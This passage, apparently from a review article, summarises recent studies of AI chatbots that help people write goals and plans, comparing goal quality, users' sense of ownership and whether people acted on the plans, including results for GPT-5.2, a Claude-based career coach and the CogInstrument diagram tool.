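| Followed the script and gave examples fitted to the goal | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Followed the steps and questioned anything vague or missing | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
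| Combined the steps, examples and questions | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Questioning vague answers helped most. If someone gave "this evening" as a cue, the scripted chatbot accepted it, while the one that gave feedback asked for something more concrete. Personalising the examples to fit the person's goal had no measurable benefit over using the script's standard ones.

Part of the improvement was built into the design, because the feedback chatbots kept people at a step until their goal had a date and a measurable result, and the coders scored goals for the same two things. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can get people to write plans that meet the criteria, but nobody followed up to see whether they carried those plans out.

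As the plans improved, people's intention to act on them fell, and the difference between the simplest chatbot and the fullest one was statistically significant. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that people may have felt the chatbot was taking over, or that spelling out the work showed them how much effort it would take. If the effort put them off, their lower intention could be more realistic, because someone who has just written down five evenings of statistics a week has a better idea of what they are agreeing to.

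### Goals that a model wrote

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) followed up with their participants. They asked 470 US adults to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three goals based on their reflections. For the other half, GPT-5.2 wrote the goals from their reflections, and the participants copied them out word for word so that both groups had to type.

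A second model scored the goals for being specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Human raters checked 90 of the goals and also scored GPT-5.2's much higher. Two weeks later, 332 participants reported which of their goals they had acted on.

| | Wrote their own goals | GPT-5.2 wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals, out of 5 | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals were theirs, out of 7 | 6.22 | 4.19 |
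| Commitment, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Confidence that they could achieve them, out of 7 | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

People also remembered their own goals better, even though the goals GPT-5.2 wrote contained more numbers and deadlines. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger for people with little general confidence in their abilities than for people with a lot of confidence. Chi and colleagues point out that less confident people may be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

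Better-worded goals can therefore do less good overall if people act on fewer of them. On average, people acted on 1.95 of their own goals and 1.43 of GPT-5.2's. For the total benefit to be equal, each GPT-5.2 goal they acted on would have to help them about 36% more than each of their own (1.95 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.36). The study didn't measure how much the goals helped.

Chi and colleagues attribute much of the gap to ownership, which accounted for 32% of the effect on action in their analysis. They measured ownership before anyone could act, so acting can't have created the feeling. But a goal that suits someone would increase both ownership and action, and GPT-5.2's goals may have been the wrong ones. The reflection covered the past year and did not ask people what they wanted next, so GPT-5.2 had to guess. People who wrote their own goals could pick something they already meant to do.

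Most people who ask for a plan have already chosen the goal. The nurse wants to pass her exam no matter who writes the timetable, so she might lose much less motivation than these participants did. They also couldn't change what GPT-5.2 wrote, whereas she can object to a chatbot's plan and ask it for revisions.

Chi and colleagues recommend that the user write a first draft and the AI suggest improvements, though they did not test this. The nurse could mark on her rota when she thinks she can study, and the chatbot could then point out that she has left no time for practice papers. Someone planning a first marathon may not know what to put in a draft, so the chatbot could write the training sessions and let the runner choose the days, routes and cues.

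### Working out the goals in conversation

A trial of an AI career coach came closer to shared writing. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three ways of setting career goals. One group worked out their goals in a conversation of about 22 minutes with Leon, a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet. Another spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions on much the same topics, and a third just typed in their goals.

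Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no support. Leon's group reported significantly more progress than the group with no support, but the difference between Leon and the written questions could be due to chance. Most of the benefit may come from twenty minutes of structured thinking, whether or not a chatbot guides it.

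Goals worked out with Leon were also much more specific, scoring 2.04 out of 4 compared with 0.85 for goals set through the written questions. In this trial, better wording came with no visible loss of progress. That fits the idea that people stay motivated if they help write the goals, but the two trials differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

Leon's users felt more accountable for their progress than people who had filled in the questionnaire. Schimpf and colleagues think this is the main thing conversation adds. The evidence is modest, since the correlation between accountability and progress was only 0.19. The nurse might still study more reliably if she expected the chatbot to ask on Sunday how the week had gone.

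### Showing people what the model has understood

People can revise a plan only if they can see what is wrong with it, and the problem may be an assumption that the plan never mentions. In *CogInstrument*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a planning tool that draws the user's reasons as a diagram next to the chat. It picks out beliefs, constraints, preferences and facts from the user's messages and puts each in a box. Arrows between the boxes show that one makes another possible, limits it or settles it.

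The nurse's diagram might have an arrow from "late shift on Tuesday" to "no session on Tuesday evening", and another from "failed statistics" to "most sessions go to statistics". If she swapped her Tuesday shift, she could correct that box and see which parts of the plan depended on it. In an ordinary chat, she would have to explain the change and check the whole timetable again.

CogInstrument makes small updates to the diagram by itself but asks the user to approve larger ones. It asks at most one clarifying question per turn, about the uncertain link that matters most. It stores the model's suggestions separately from what the user has confirmed. If the model guessed that the nurse had free evenings, the tool could use that guess in a draft timetable but would not record it as a fact about her unless she agreed. When she started another plan, the tool could offer to reuse a pattern such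 as "limited time", which she could accept or reject.

Twelve experienced chatbot users, aged 21 to 28, tried both CogInstrument and an ordinary chat with the same model, GPT-5.3. They used one to plan two trips and the other to make a fitness plan and a study plan. Partway through each task, the researcher added three conflicting constraints. On a 17-item questionnaire, participants rated CogInstrument 5.80 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.34 for the ordinary chat. One participant resolved a misunderstanding by changing an arrow from "constraint" to "support". Another said the tool "makes me feel like I am the owner of this logic".

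Wang and colleagues wrote the questionnaire around the features they had built, which favoured the diagram. Some of its questions were about seeing how ideas depend on each other, which an ordinary chat doesn't show. The two systems did equally well on a standard usability questionnaire, but participants found CogInstrument more mentally demanding. The researchers did not measure whether the plans were better or the diagrams accurate, and nobody carried out a plan.

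A tired parent may not want to maintain a diagram. A draft plan that states its assumptions would give her some of the same benefit, especially if each assumption appeared beside the session it affects.

### Whether people carry the plans out

Of these studies, only the Bloom trial used records from a device to check what people did. The career-coach trial and Chi and colleagues relied on people's own reports, which can overstate what they did, as the research on if-then plans suggests. The five-chatbot experiment measured intentions and the CogInstrument study measured opinions of the tool, but neither measured what people went on to do.

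Some studies ask for opinions about future behaviour, which can be mistaken for evidence of behaviour. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), raters compared two coaching plans for each of 49 people and chose the one they thought more likely to keep someone going in the long term. They picked the personalised plan in 174 of 245 judgements and rated it the best plan overall in 175, so they may have assumed that people would follow the plan they themselves preferred.

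People's opinions of a coach don't necessarily match what they do. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, had 13 people use three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach over six weeks. All three made a plan with the user and prompted a check-in every two days, but they expressed different amounts of empathy. Participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, yet average steps increased more with the more empathetic versions. The study was small and had no group without a coach, so it is weak evidence that empathy helps, but it is a reason to measure both opinions and behaviour.

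A much larger trial suggests that people often do act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal matter such as their health. Of those, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

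Following the advice did not improve people's well-being, though. Two weeks may be too short for some advice to help, and a single step, such as talking to a manager, is much easier to report as done than seven weeks of study. Still, a developer who counted only how many people followed the advice would have called it a success.
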